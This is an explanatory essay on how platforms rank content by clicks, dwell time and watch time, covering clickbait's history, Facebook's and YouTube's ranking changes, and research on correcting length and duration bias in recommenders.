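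The remedy depends on the platform learning an item's value after each click, from a rating, a survey answer or some sign in the user's later behaviour, and creators might learn to game that as well. A permanent ban also does little to stop someone who can post the same item again from a new account. And because this model treats each item's value as fixed, it can't show whether a ranking encourages creators to do better work, the question Immorlica and colleagues built their model to answer.

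### Headlines before recommenders

Both models derive creators' behaviour from a measure, so the historical claim that platforms' measures produced clickbait needs separate evidence. Quartz's *Facebook can't kill clickbait* made a strong version of this claim, arguing in response to one of Facebook's crackdowns that annoying headlines were the company's own fault.

People used exaggerated promises to attract audiences long before recommender systems existed. *Click it or Leave it* (2026) traces the practice to Renaissance Europe, where rhetoricians cultivated exaggeration and playwrights drew in audiences with hyperbole. The word "clickbait" itself became popular in the mid-2000s, before most social media companies had made recommendation central. In 2001, Jonah Peretti, later known for the viral news site BuzzFeed, pulled off a successful online prank while he was a student at MIT. According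 to *How the Media Came to Embrace Clickbait* (Wu, 2016), the experience led him to investigate what makes people click on a story.

Publishers also had financial reasons to seek clicks, regardless of how platforms ranked their feeds. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) lists several pressures that came with the move online. Each article now competes for readers separately, whereas newspapers sold articles as a bundle. Publishers can count the readers of every story and test several headlines for it, as Upworthy and *The New York Times* have done. Some outlets pay journalists by the click, and more traffic brings more advertising revenue. These pressures would reward an enticing headline even on a publisher's own front page, with no recommender involved.

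In *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2020), Kevin Munger argues that recommendations from other people on social media came to replace expensive investment in good journalism as a way to build a reputation. Newspapers once had to earn readers' trust over years, but when a friend shares an article, readers may open it without having heard of the publisher. A new site could therefore find a large audience quickly, even if the feed carrying its stories was not ranked by clicks.

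### The rise and fall of curiosity headlines

The best argument for blaming the ranking comes from publishers that specialised in curiosity headlines. Upworthy's audience grew tenfold in a year, to 50 million readers by early 2014, according to Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works*. Nickl and colleagues link this growth to a Facebook feed that favoured items with many clicks, and say Upworthy's stories flooded it in 2013.

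People who worked with Upworthy describe its strategy as deliberate. Michael Wertheim, a consultant who helped launch the site, told Gizmodo Australia of "a maniacal focus" on gaming Facebook's system. Editors there said they had not known how big the algorithm would let them become. Upworthy also published slide shows that taught others its methods, and imitators appeared, including Distractify. The models predict this sort of adaptation, but in them creators calculate the best response, whereas these creators copied a successful formula.

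Upworthy's traffic fell after Facebook began changing its ranking around November 2013. In December, Facebook announced that it would give more prominence to "high-quality" articles. According to Upworthy's own figures, reported by KPBS (2017), monthly visitors dropped from a peak of 87 million to 68 million in December and 49 million in January. By November 2014 the site had about 20 million.

Other publishers provide a rough comparison. Business Insider found that traffic to Distractify and two similar sites, Elite Daily and ViralNova, also declined between November and December. An executive at the measurement company comScore told Digiday that seasonal changes would not explain drops of 30 percent. A general decline in web traffic would not explain the pattern either, because BuzzFeed's traffic grew in January and Poynter (2014) named Mental Floss as an apparent winner from the new ranking.

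It isn't conclusive, though. BuzzFeed was also well known for clickbait, so a change aimed at clickbait should have hurt it too. Upworthy told Digiday that it saw no evidence of a change in the traffic Facebook sent, and that the figures for late 2013 had been an unusual spike. Poynter also thought the decline looked less dramatic over a longer period. The Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014) reports that the company's leaders blamed themselves when traffic was still falling that spring. Upworthy depended on Facebook, so it had reason not to criticise it. But its tests also show that its headlines became less effective as the site aged, so readers tiring of them could explain part of the decline.

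The episode is good evidence that a feed's ranking can determine how many people see a style of headline. It is much weaker evidence that ranking created the style, because Upworthy would have found curiosity headlines useful anywhere people could click on them. The company adapted again in February 2014, when its traffic was falling, by introducing "attention minutes", a measure of the time visitors actively spent on the site. Contently's *Why Brands Need to Pay Attention to Upworthy's Battle With Facebook* (2014) describes this as a response to the criticism that people did not engage with its stories after clicking.

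### Counting clickbait

If ranking by clicks produced clickbait, the share of clickbait headlines should have grown as ranked feeds spread. Nickl and colleagues looked for changes in about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from four outlets, *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Times of India* and ABC News Australia, and went back to the early 2000s. Most of the rest came from a collection covering news sites in 20 countries from 2010 onwards. For comparison, they used Upworthy's headlines as a sample of clickbait and the titles of scientific papers as its opposite.

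On most features, news headlines moved towards Upworthy's style. They grew by about a quarter of a word per year, became more negative, and more often contained a pronoun or a word such as "why". In 2000, roughly half of the headlines in *The New York Times* were noun phrases, like "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but that form became much rarer. The trends were similar at outlets with higher and lower ratings for journalistic quality and appeared across sections of *The New York Times*, so a shift towards tabloids or celebrity news can't explain them.

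Still, a long headline with a pronoun may be honest. The researchers do not claim to have found the cause of the change, and because they fitted a single trend to the whole period, they can't tell whether it accelerated once feeds began ranking by clicks. They also point out that headlines may have grown because space on a web page costs almost nothing, whereas print had forced editors to be brief.

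A smaller study that asked people to identify clickbait found no increase. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes You CLIC*, sampled Croatian news headlines from 2000 to 2024, and five volunteers judged each one. They labelled 53 percent of the 2,907 usable headlines as clickbait, and the share stayed around half throughout. If that is right, clickbait was already common in Croatia before ranked feeds existed. However, the sample has only about 116 headlines for each of its 25 dates, so the study could have missed a change of several percentage points. The volunteers agreed only moderately well, and because they saw headlines without the articles, they could not tell whether a headline was misleading. The style of headlines could also have changed, as Nickl and colleagues found, without any change in the share that readers consider clickbait.

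McCutcheon and Brogly (2024), in *Interrupted time series analysis of clickbait on worldwide news websites, 2016-2023*, used software to score 451 million links and headings from 26,212 news sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means certain clickbait, the average was 0.33. Scores fell slightly before the Covid pandemic and the 2020 American election, and rose slightly afterwards. *Large-scale news headline quality analysis*, a thesis that includes this work, reports a similar pattern in 7.4 million Canadian headlines. The data begin in September 2016, too late to capture the rise of curiosity headlines, and they include some menu links as well as headlines. They still suggest that clickbait did not disappear from news sites in the years after Facebook acted against it.

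Readers still come across clickbait. AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) describes an Australian study in which 55 adults submitted 1,564 pieces of online content and identified 322 as false, misleading or untrustworthy. More than two thirds of the examples were text, especially headlines on social media, and mainstream outlets that used clickbait headlines were among the most common sources. The study had too few participants to estimate how much of the news is clickbait.

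Publishers may also keep using a headline style after it stops attracting extra clicks. Nickl and colleagues cite a study in which journalists made headlines longer when rewriting them for an online audience, although length had no effect on the clickthrough rate. They add that headline writers learn from one another's work.

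## Dwell time on articles and search results

Dwell time is the time a user spends on a page after clicking through to it. Unlike clickthrough rate, it gives a recommender some evidence of whether users were glad they clicked. Someone who opens a story with a misleading headline will often notice within seconds and leave, while someone who finds what the headline promised has a reason to stay. Platforms can record dwell time almost as easily as clicks, so engineers could adopt it without going back to ratings or surveys.

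### Timing a visit

The most direct way to measure dwell time is to put a timer in the page. Browsers produce a "focus" event when a page becomes the active window and a "blur" event when the user switches to something else, and a script can add up the time between each focus and the next blur. *Time Matters* (2024) reports that MSN, Microsoft's news portal, runs a timer on each article that stops when the reader leaves the page, and that it counts playing time for videos.

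No such timer can detect whether anybody is reading. If someone leaves an article open and goes to make tea, the page stays in focus and the timer keeps running. The timer also misses real reading time when someone reads a recipe on one half of the screen while typing a shopping list on the other, because the recipe page is out of focus.

A search engine usually can't put a script in other people's pages, so it estimates dwell time from its own server logs, as the interval between a user's click on a result and their next click or query. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) describes a search for "Garfield" in which the estimate from the server log was 145 seconds, but the page was open in the browser for only 40. The estimate was too high because the interval includes whatever else the person did before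 returning, such as checking email. If the person never returns, the log gives no dwell time.

*Personalized Web Search* (2015) tested a ranking method on a dataset that graded results by dwell time. Under 50 time units counted as irrelevant, 50 to 399 as relevant, and 400 or more as highly relevant. A click that was the last action in a session also got the top grade, on the assumption that the searcher had found the answer, but a searcher who gives up after a useless page leaves the same record.

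People can read a post in a feed without clicking on anything. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn therefore measures two dwell times. One starts when at least half of a post is visible on the screen, and the other is the time a member spends on the content after clicking.

### Thirty seconds as a sign of satisfaction

Search researchers commonly counted a click as satisfied if the user spent at least 30 seconds on the page, a rule dating to a 2005 study by Fox and colleagues. In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues compared dwell times with human judgements to see how well a single threshold could work.

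They sampled 7,500 queries and the resulting clicks from ten days of a commercial search engine's logs. For each click, two judges looked at the query, the queries before and after it, and the page the searcher had opened, then rated the searcher's satisfaction on a five-point scale. A third judge settled disagreements. The top two ratings counted as satisfied. The judges did not see the dwell times, because seeing them would have biased their ratings. The ratings are informed guesses, since the judges were not the searchers.

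Two of the clicks show how the 30-second rule can be wrong in both directions. Someone searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a page that was difficult to read, and the judges rated the click a failure. Someone else wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and spent 19 seconds on an easy page, which the judges rated a success. It takes longer to realize that a difficult medical article doesn't help than to read an easy list of side dishes.

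Kim and colleagues grouped clicks by the topic of the page, the type of query and the reading difficulty to see how thresholds should vary. They fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks in each group and another to those of dissatisfied clicks. The point where the curves cross is the threshold above which a click is more likely to be satisfied. This required more data than the judges could label, so they used 91,000 other clicks and counted a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then rephrased the query.

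The curves crossed at about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and more than 200 for difficult ones. On the difficult pages, the most common length of a failed visit was over 50 seconds, so the 30-second rule would count a typical failure as a success. The crossing points are high partly because the researchers chose a sample in which half the clicks were failures. The judges rated 82.8 percent of ordinary clicks as satisfied, and at that rate a much shorter visit is more likely to be a success than a failure.

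The high success rate also makes accuracy hard to interpret, since a program that labelled every click as satisfied would be right 82.8 percent of the time. The researchers therefore tested their predictions on 3,204 judged clicks, half of them satisfied, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A program that used only dwell time was right 56.8 percent of the time. One that used the topic, the type of query and the reading difficulty, without dwell time, reached 73.7 percent, and adding the dwell time in seconds made no significant difference. But accuracy rose to about 81 percent when the program compared each dwell time with those typical of satisfied and dissatisfied visits to similar pages.

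More precise timing didn't solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues compared timing methods, the time a page was open in the browser correctly predicted whether searchers were satisfied in only 50.9 percent of cases, little better than chance and worse than the cruder server logs. Satisfied searchers kept the page open for 71.5 seconds on average and dissatisfied ones for 67.9. The researchers' explanation is that readers may quickly leave a good result by following a link to an even better page. When they added the time spent on pages reached by such links, accuracy rose to 60.1 percent.

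Google still uses a version of the rule. In August 2025, its head of search defended the company's AI features against worries that they were taking traffic from websites, saying that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier (Reid, 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*). PPC Land's *Google executives contradict research on AI search traffic impact* reports that she defined these as clicks after which the user does not quickly go back.

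### Yahoo ranks by dwell time

A recommender has more freedom than a search engine in what it shows, so a bias towards slow pages can do more damage. Yi, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Clicks*, describe how Yahoo tried to remove this bias before ranking by dwell time. People spend different amounts of time on articles, slideshows and videos, and on phones and desktop computers. Yahoo therefore compared each visit with others in the same context, then converted it to the equivalent time on an article:

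z = (ln t − μ_context) ÷ σ_context

converted time = exp(μ_article + σ_article × z)

Here t is the dwell time in seconds, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of dwell time in each context. The first line calculates how far the visit was above or below average for its own context, and the second finds the article visit that was equally far above or below average for articles. The logarithm keeps a few very long visits from dominating the averages.

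Yahoo tried two ways of training a ranking model on dwell time. In the first, the model predicted an item's average dwell time instead of clicks. In the second, it still predicted clicks, but training gave more weight to clicks on items with a long average dwell time. Averaging over readers greatly reduces the effect of a browser tab that one reader left open, but it also discards information about which readers stayed.

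In an offline test, the researchers scored the models with NDCG@10, which gives a list of ten items a higher score the closer the relevant ones are to the top, up to a maximum of 1. A model trained on clicks scored 0.568 and the best model using dwell time scored 0.582, a relative gain of about 2.5 percent. Yahoo then tried dwell-time ranking on live traffic, and clicks rose too. This is encouraging, since ranking by something other than clicks would normally be expected to reduce clicks. Perhaps people open more stories when the last few were worth opening. But only two of the three groups of users in the test had the same type of model, so comparisons with the third can't separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of a different model.

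### Facebook's change of August 2014

Facebook had a more urgent reason to look beyond clicks, which El-Arini and Tang explained in *News Feed FYI* in August 2014. Its ranking favoured posts with click-baiting headlines because they got many clicks, and these posts could drown out those from friends. When the company surveyed users about what they wanted in their feeds, 80 percent of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. The survey is direct evidence that people's stated preferences differed from their clicks, but it asked about kinds of headlines, and the announcement gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions.

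Facebook identified clickbait from two signs in people's behaviour, and only later from its wording, using trained classifiers. The first sign was how long people spent away from the site after clicking on a link. Coming straight back suggested that they had not found what they wanted, while a longer absence suggested that the article was worth reading. The second was the ratio of clicks to likes and comments. If many people opened an article but few liked it or commented on it when they returned, Facebook took this as a sign that the article had disappointed them.

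Each sign has a weakness. Time away is a server-side measure like a search engine's, so it includes the time of someone who clicks on a link and then puts the phone in a pocket. The second sign counts against articles that people value but don't want to "like". Facebook later acknowledged this problem in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (Blank and Xu, 2016), which gives the examples of an article about a serious current event and sad news from a friend.

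In the change announced in 2014, Facebook also favoured links posted in its standard format over links in photo captions. The standard format showed the beginning of the article, which addressed clickbait at an earlier stage by giving people more information before they clicked. In the company's studies, links in this format got twice as many clicks. El-Arini and Tang expected only a small set of publishers, those who frequently posted clickbait headlines, to lose reach.

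Publishers worried that Facebook would mistake brevity for clickbait. Digiday reported that stories on Quartz typically ran about 400 words and that *USA Today*'s sports site For the Win aimed for 300 or fewer. *The Onion* had just published a 153-word piece. Matt Galligan of the news service Circa protested that brevity was his company's whole purpose. Digiday also noted that Upworthy might benefit, because it claimed well over 100 million "attention minutes" a month.

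Chartbeat's *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes* replied that short articles would be fine. Chartbeat measures reading time for publishers, and its data showed that most page views got less than 15 seconds of attention. Chartbeat argued that Facebook's threshold was probably low, since Facebook was looking for people who came "straight back", and that a short story that delivered what its headline promised would pass. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, even the 153-word piece takes 38 seconds. The argument is weaker for a page that gives a football score in its first line, because a satisfied reader can leave after three seconds.

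The reply also depends on Facebook using time only to detect quick returns. A ranking that gives credit for every additional second puts short articles at a disadvantage, even honest ones. Facebook moved some way in that direction in April 2016, when it began to predict how likely a user was to click on an article and then spend time reading it. Blank and Xu explain that the company excluded loading time, so that slow pages would not benefit, and counted reading time only "within a threshold" so as not to favour longer articles. They did not publish the threshold.

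### The slideshow that beats the article

The earlier invented example shows what dwell time corrects and, with one change, what it misses. Headline A misleads its readers, who leave after an average of 12 seconds, while B's readers stay for 90. Now suppose a slideshow, C, replaces the specialist essay. Its title promises a surprising photograph, which comes last. Readers take an average of 120 seconds to reach it, and only 30 percent of the people who clicked are glad they did.

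| | CTR | Average dwell time | Seconds per impression | Share of clickers satisfied | Satisfied readers per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline A | 10% | 12 s | 1.2 | 20% | 20 |
| Headline B | 6% | 90 s | 5.4 | 80% | 48 |
| Slideshow C | 8% | 120 s | 9.6 | 30% | 24 |

Multiplying CTR by average dwell time gives the expected dwell time per impression. Ranking by this product puts B well ahead of A, which corrects the CTR ranker's mistake. But it puts C first, even though C satisfies only half as many readers as B.

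A page can score well on dwell time by being worth reading or by making people wait for what they came for. A publisher who understands the measure can split an article over several pages, or put the answer in the last paragraph. This is gaming, just as writing a misleading headline to attract clicks is. In the example, the misleading headline wastes 12 seconds of each disappointed reader's time, and the slideshow wastes two minutes.

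### Correcting for length

Newer systems try to limit the advantage that dwell time gives to long items. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes one that recommends articles in the Top Stories section of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The researchers wanted users to get information efficiently, and they reasoned that an increase in dwell time from 1 second to 15 matters much more than an increase from 601 to 615.

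Their method first discards clicks that probably led to no real reading. A click counts as a "valid read" if it lasts more than about 15 seconds, a threshold that 19 percent of clicks failed to reach. To be fair to short items, the system also accepts a shorter visit if it beats the shortest 10 percent of visits to the same item. It accepts short visits from people who clicked on fewer than seven items in the past week as well, because it has so little other data about them. Anything under 5 seconds is out. The system then gives each valid read a weight in training:

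weight = 2.319 ÷ (1 + exp(−(t − 15) ÷ 20)) − 0.744

The weight rises fastest at 15 seconds, where it is 0.42. It reaches 0.83 at 30 seconds and 1.52 at 90 seconds. It never exceeds 1.58, so a ten-minute visit counts for hardly more than a two-minute visit.

WeChat tested the system for seven days on nearly 5 million users. CTR rose by 2.6 percent, and people saw and clicked on more items. Total dwell time fell, as the researchers had expected. Short visits became longer and the longest ones became shorter, which Xie and colleagues interpret as better reading. That is plausible, but they did not ask users, and a week is too short to show how publishers would respond. The system's advantage in offline tests is less informative, because the researchers scored every model on how well it predicted valid reads, which is what they had trained theirs to do.

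LinkedIn compares each visit with similar ones because, according to *LiRank* (2024), a fixed threshold would favour types of post that people naturally spend longer on. Its model predicts whether a member's visit to a post will last longer than, for example, 90 percent of visits to posts of the same type, in the same position in the feed and on the same platform, such as a phone. The company recalculates these thresholds daily as habits change. Adding the prediction to its ranking raised overall time spent by 0.8 percent, time per post by 1 percent and the number of sessions by 0.2 percent.

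The invented example shows which kinds of correction would put B back in first place. The table gives each item's score per 1,000 impressions, assuming for simplicity that every visit lasts the average time for that item. The scores for Yahoo's method are also based on an assumed typical visit of 60 seconds for an article and 120 seconds for a slideshow.

| How the ranker scores a visit | A | B | C | First place |
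|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second counts | 1,200 | 5,400 | 9,600 | C |
| One point if it lasts 30 seconds | 0 | 60 | 80 | C |
| Seconds, up to a maximum of 60 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 4,800 | C |
| WeChat's weights | 33 | 91 | 125 | C |
| Seconds, converted to article time by Yahoo's method | 1,200 | 5,400 | 4,800 | B |

Thresholds, caps and flattened curves all reduce C's lead without removing it. They treat B's 90 seconds and C's 120 as equal or nearly equal, so C still ranks higher because it gets more clicks. Yahoo's conversion works here because C's 120 seconds are only average for a slideshow and become 60, while B's 90 seconds are above average for an article and stay at 90.

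Comparing dwell times only among items of the same type, however, discards any evidence that people get more out of one type than another. An average slideshow and an average article get the same score, even if readers regret most slideshows. The method also depends on the platform sorting items correctly. If a publisher spreads one article over ten pages and labels it an article, it will be compared with articles that take a minute to read. Even among honestly labelled articles, those that withhold the answer until the end will tend to have longer dwell times than those that give it at once.

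*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) still lists long dwell among the main actions the feed optimises for, alongside a like, comment or share. The threshold for long dwell depends on the type of post. LinkedIn chose long dwell over these more visible reactions for its post search engine because, according to *Introducing Semantic Capability in LinkedIn's Content Search Engine* (2024), people hesitate to react to old posts or to posts by strangers. The company also used a GPT language model to assess whether each of the top ten search results was well written and answered the query. A post could pass this check even if it took only a few seconds to read.

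## Watch time on video platforms

Watch time is the time a user spends watching one video or all the videos in a session. It plays the same role for video as dwell time does for articles, but platforms can measure it more reliably because their own players record every second of playback, although a video can keep playing after the user has left. YouTube began ranking by watch time in 2012, two years before Facebook began using reading time to identify clickbait.

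### From views to minutes

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when his team cared most about the number of views. Its engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. But the team then noticed that users often hopped quickly from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

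Goodrow gave the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight. YouTube might recommend a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout mentioned in the title, but the video would show a man in his living room talking about the fight. If the user tried three more videos like it, YouTube would record four views and count them as a success. Goodrow's team decided that frequent clicking was a poor sign of value and that time spent watching a video was a better one.

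On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20 percent in one day. Goodrow says the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. Even if total watch time had only held steady, a 20 percent fall in views would mean that the average view was 25 percent longer, so many of the lost views must have involved very little watching.

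Some creators called YouTube to say the site was broken. One said he had quit his job to make videos, could no longer pay his mortgage and would have to go back to work. According to Goodrow, the man's videos were misleading. The drop is clearer evidence of the power of ranking than Upworthy's slow decline, because it came on the day of the change.

In a post for creators that August, YouTube explained that its old suggestions had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and mentioned "cleavage thumbnails". It now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer spent watching YouTube, including time spent on later videos. The company reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they had found. It also expected creators to gain more engaged audiences and more revenue. YouTube compared its 4 billion hours of viewing a month with the several hours of television an average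 household watched every day, and concluded that it had a lot of growing to do.

YouTube offered no evidence in the post that longer viewing meant happier viewers, and the expected revenue didn't depend on their being happier. Measuring whole sessions can also undervalue useful videos. If someone watches a two-minute video on bleeding a radiator and then leaves to do it, the video has served them well, but it earns less credit than one that leaves them looking for another because it ended the session.

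Creators were already trying to exploit the new measure. Some made shorter videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each, and others made longer ones to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither tactic would necessarily work. It was optimising for longer sessions, so getting viewers to watch most of a short video was not enough, and viewers might abandon a video that dragged on.

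The warning about long videos was only partly convincing. Suppose viewers watch an average of three minutes of a four-minute video. If its creator pads it to ten minutes and they watch an average of four, more of them leave before the end, but watch time still rises by a third.

### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day by 2016, ten times the level then. Corby-Tuech, in *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, takes these details from a book by John Doerr, an investor who promotes measurable company goals. Doerr said in an interview with ICE, a stock exchange operator, that a billion hours was about 20 percent of the world's television viewing.

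YouTube was a third of the way to its daily watch-time target when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014. She later wrote that "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people" (quoted in MediaPost). YouTube reached the target in October 2016. Goodrow calculated in *You know what's cool?* that one person would need more than 100,000 years to watch that much video. By 2019, 700 million of the daily hours went to videos that YouTube had recommended, according to WBUR (2019).

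YouTube's company-wide watch time target affected more than its ranking model. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that YouTube used such metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid its staff.

### Predicting seconds with a model built for clicks

To rank by watch time, YouTube has to estimate the expected watch time per impression for each video it might show, treating an impression without a click as zero seconds. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how to get this estimate from logistic regression, the standard tool for predicting clicks, by changing how much each training example counts.

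An impression gets the label 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. Its weight is the number of seconds watched if there was a click, and 1 if there wasn't. A click followed by 100 seconds of viewing therefore affects the model as much as 100 clicks followed by one second each.

Logistic regression learns the odds of a click, meaning the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. With weights, it learns the total weight of the clicked impressions divided by that of the others. For N impressions and k clicks, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ:

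weighted odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) ÷ (N − k)

The expected watch time per impression has the same numerator, but divides it by all N impressions:

expected watch time = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) ÷ N

Combining the two gives:

weighted odds = expected watch time ÷ (1 − k/N)

The fraction k/N is the clickthrough rate. When it is small, 1 ÷ (1 − k/N) is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time.

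Suppose a video gets 1,000 impressions and 50 clicks, and everyone who clicks watches for 100 seconds. The total is 5,000 seconds, so the true expected watch time is 5 seconds per impression. The weighted odds are 5,000 ÷ 950, or 5.26, which is about 5 percent too high.

YouTube's actual model is a neural network that estimates separate odds for each user and video. It outputs the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube exponentiates this and uses the result as the predicted watch time in seconds. srome's blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* shows that the derivation also works for individual predictions, but fails when clicks are common. In a simulation where users clicked on half of all impressions, the odds were 12.6, while the true average watch time was 6.3.

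YouTube's clickthrough rates are usually low enough for the odds to be close to expected watch time. Its *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs* give a range of 2 to 10 percent for half of all channels and videos, which implies that the odds overestimate watch time by 2 to 11 percent. The error grows with the clickthrough rate. Suppose one video gets 100 clicks of 50 seconds per 1,000 impressions and another gets 20 clicks of 250 seconds. Both have an expected watch time of 5.0 seconds, but their odds are 5.56 and 5.10, so the approximation slightly favours the video with more clicks and shorter views.

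Clickable videos get a larger advantage from the objective itself. Expected watch time per impression, like expected dwell time, rises with clickthrough rate, so an enticing thumbnail still helps as long as viewers don't leave at once. Using data that YouTube began giving creators in 2018, Wilson found in *Clickbait Works! The secret to getting views with the YouTube algorithm* that clickthrough rate was by far the best predictor of whether a new video got views from recommendations. This is partly because a video with more clicks per impression gets more views from the same number of impressions. But the finding is also consistent with a system that still rewards clicks while penalising those that lead to little viewing.

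### Long videos collect time by being long

Watch time depends on a video's length as well as on how much the viewer likes it, which researchers call duration bias. A viewer who gives up halfway through a ten-minute video has watched for five minutes, longer than someone who finishes a one-minute clip.

Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, measured the effect on WeChat Channels, a Chinese short-video service, using data on videos of at most a minute. They trained seven recommendation models to predict watch time and compared their choices with those of a rule that always picked the longest videos. The best model, which took users' tastes into account, picked videos with a total watch time of 206, less than 2 percent more than the rule's 203. Random choice gave 117.

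Viewers were worse off than the totals show. The models trained on watch time recommended videos that people had abandoned within two seconds only about 8 percent less often than random choice did. In two of the models, videos of exactly 60 seconds made up more than half of all recommendations, while those under 20 seconds made up less than 1.5 percent.

The bias can also reinforce itself. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) reports that impressions on Kuaishou, a Chinese rival of TikTok, shifted towards longer videos over 11 months. The researchers attribute this to the platform's goal of increasing watch time. Longer videos get more impressions, so they supply more of the next model's training data, and they also get larger weights in a method like YouTube's. Creators uploading longer videos could also account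 for some of the shift.

Zheng and colleagues propose to rank by watch-time gain, which compares each viewing with others of similarly long videos:

watch-time gain = (watch time − average for that length) ÷ standard deviation for that length

This is similar to Yahoo's correction for dwell time, but it adjusts for video length instead of page type. To keep length from affecting the predictions, the researchers removed it from the model's inputs. They also trained a second model to estimate a video's length from the first model's prediction, and penalised the first model whenever the estimate was accurate.

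Ranking by watch-time gain cut the share of 60-second videos to about 19 percent in the two models and raised the share of those under 20 seconds to about 9 percent. The full method also reduced quickly abandoned videos by about 7 percent on WeChat's data and usually by 10 percent or more on Kuaishou's. This reduction is more persuasive than the much larger improvement in watch-time gain, because the researchers had trained the method to predict watch-time gain. They worked only with stored data, so they could not see how viewers would respond to a feed ranked this way.

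Kuaishou's engineers used a different correction and tested it on live traffic. They split videos into 30 groups by length and converted each watch time into a quantile, its rank among all viewings in the same group. A single model predicts the quantile for a given user and video. The system then converts that quantile back into seconds for videos of that length and ranks videos by the predicted watch time.

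In a 24-hour A/B test, Kuaishou gave each version of the service to 5 percent of its users, more than 15 million people. The quantile method raised watch time by 0.746 percent compared with a model that predicted seconds directly. Kuaishou, whose typical improvement was around 0.1 percent, adopted the method. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

The test also included an adaptation of YouTube's method, which raised watch time by 0.184 percent. Videos on Kuaishou fill the screen and play automatically, so there are no clicks to predict. The engineers instead gave the label 1 to any viewing that lasted longer than 60 percent of all viewings. About 40 percent of viewings therefore had that label, which was far too many for YouTube's approximation, so the engineers had to correct the odds explicitly.

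The quantile method resembles watch-time gain but has a different purpose. Zhan and colleagues wanted to predict watch time better so that Kuaishou could increase it. They regard people's tendency to spend longer on longer videos as a natural effect that the prediction should keep. If a user is equally interested in a short clip and a long video, the quantile method ranks the long video first, whereas watch-time gain ranks them equally.

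Zheng and colleagues give a commercial reason why companies that run short-video apps might accept their correction. These apps place adverts between videos, so showing longer videos brings in no additional advertising. YouTube also places adverts inside videos, so it has more to gain from longer videos.

### Completion rate and the last second

The simplest remedy for duration bias is completion rate, the share of a video's length that a user watches. But this measure favors short videos instead, because people finish them more often. Park, Naaman and Berger (2016), in *A Data-driven Study of View Duration on YouTube*, examined 1,125 random YouTube videos and 1,814 viewings by 158 people who had installed a browser extension. Viewers watched a much smaller share of longer videos, and length explained much of the variation between videos.

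The following invented figures show how the choice of measure can decide which of three videos comes first.

| | Length | Average watch time for that length | Standard deviation | This video's watch time | Completion rate | Watch-time gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance clip | 15 s | 11 s | 4 s | 12 s | 80% | 0.25 |
| Recipe | 60 s | 30 s | 15 s | 39 s | 65% | 0.6 |
| Travel diary | 180 s | 63 s | 45 s | 54 s | 30% | −0.2 |

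The travel diary ranks first by watch time, although viewers leave it sooner than they leave most videos of its length. The dance clip ranks first by completion rate, although its rate is only slightly higher than that of other 15-second clips. The recipe ranks first by watch-time gain because it holds its audience best for its length.

A creator whose reach depends on completion rate can easily raise it by shortening the video, as some YouTubers did in 2012, or by promising something at the start and withholding it until the last second. Shortening may improve a rambling video, but making viewers wait wastes their time, as the slideshow in the earlier example did. Watch-time gain removes the advantage of shortening because it compares short clips with other short clips. It still rewards withholding, because viewers will watch a recipe video longer if the crucial ingredient is revealed only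 at the end.

Park and colleagues also found that people watched a larger share of a video when it had more likes per view, which supports the idea that viewing time reflects enjoyment. But people also watched a larger share when a video had more negative comments, even after the researchers took the videos' length, age and category into account. Perhaps some videos hold people by making them angry or anxious. The study can't establish this, because it compared videos that also differed in many other ways.

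### What a view means on YouTube Shorts

Views are still the number that creators and advertisers see, but what counts as a view has changed. According to PPC Land, on 31 March 2025 YouTube stopped requiring a minimum watch time for a view on Shorts, its short-video feed. Videos in the feed play automatically, so a view is now little more than an impression, and it counts even if the viewer swipes away as soon as the video starts.

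A decade earlier, Facebook counted a view after three seconds, and Goodrow was frustrated that the press compared the two companies on that basis. He told Business Insider that views were "not a good measure for us". The new rule changes the public count and doesn't necessarily affect the ranking, but it makes comparisons misleading, because a video's views may rise after March 2025 even if nobody watches more of it.

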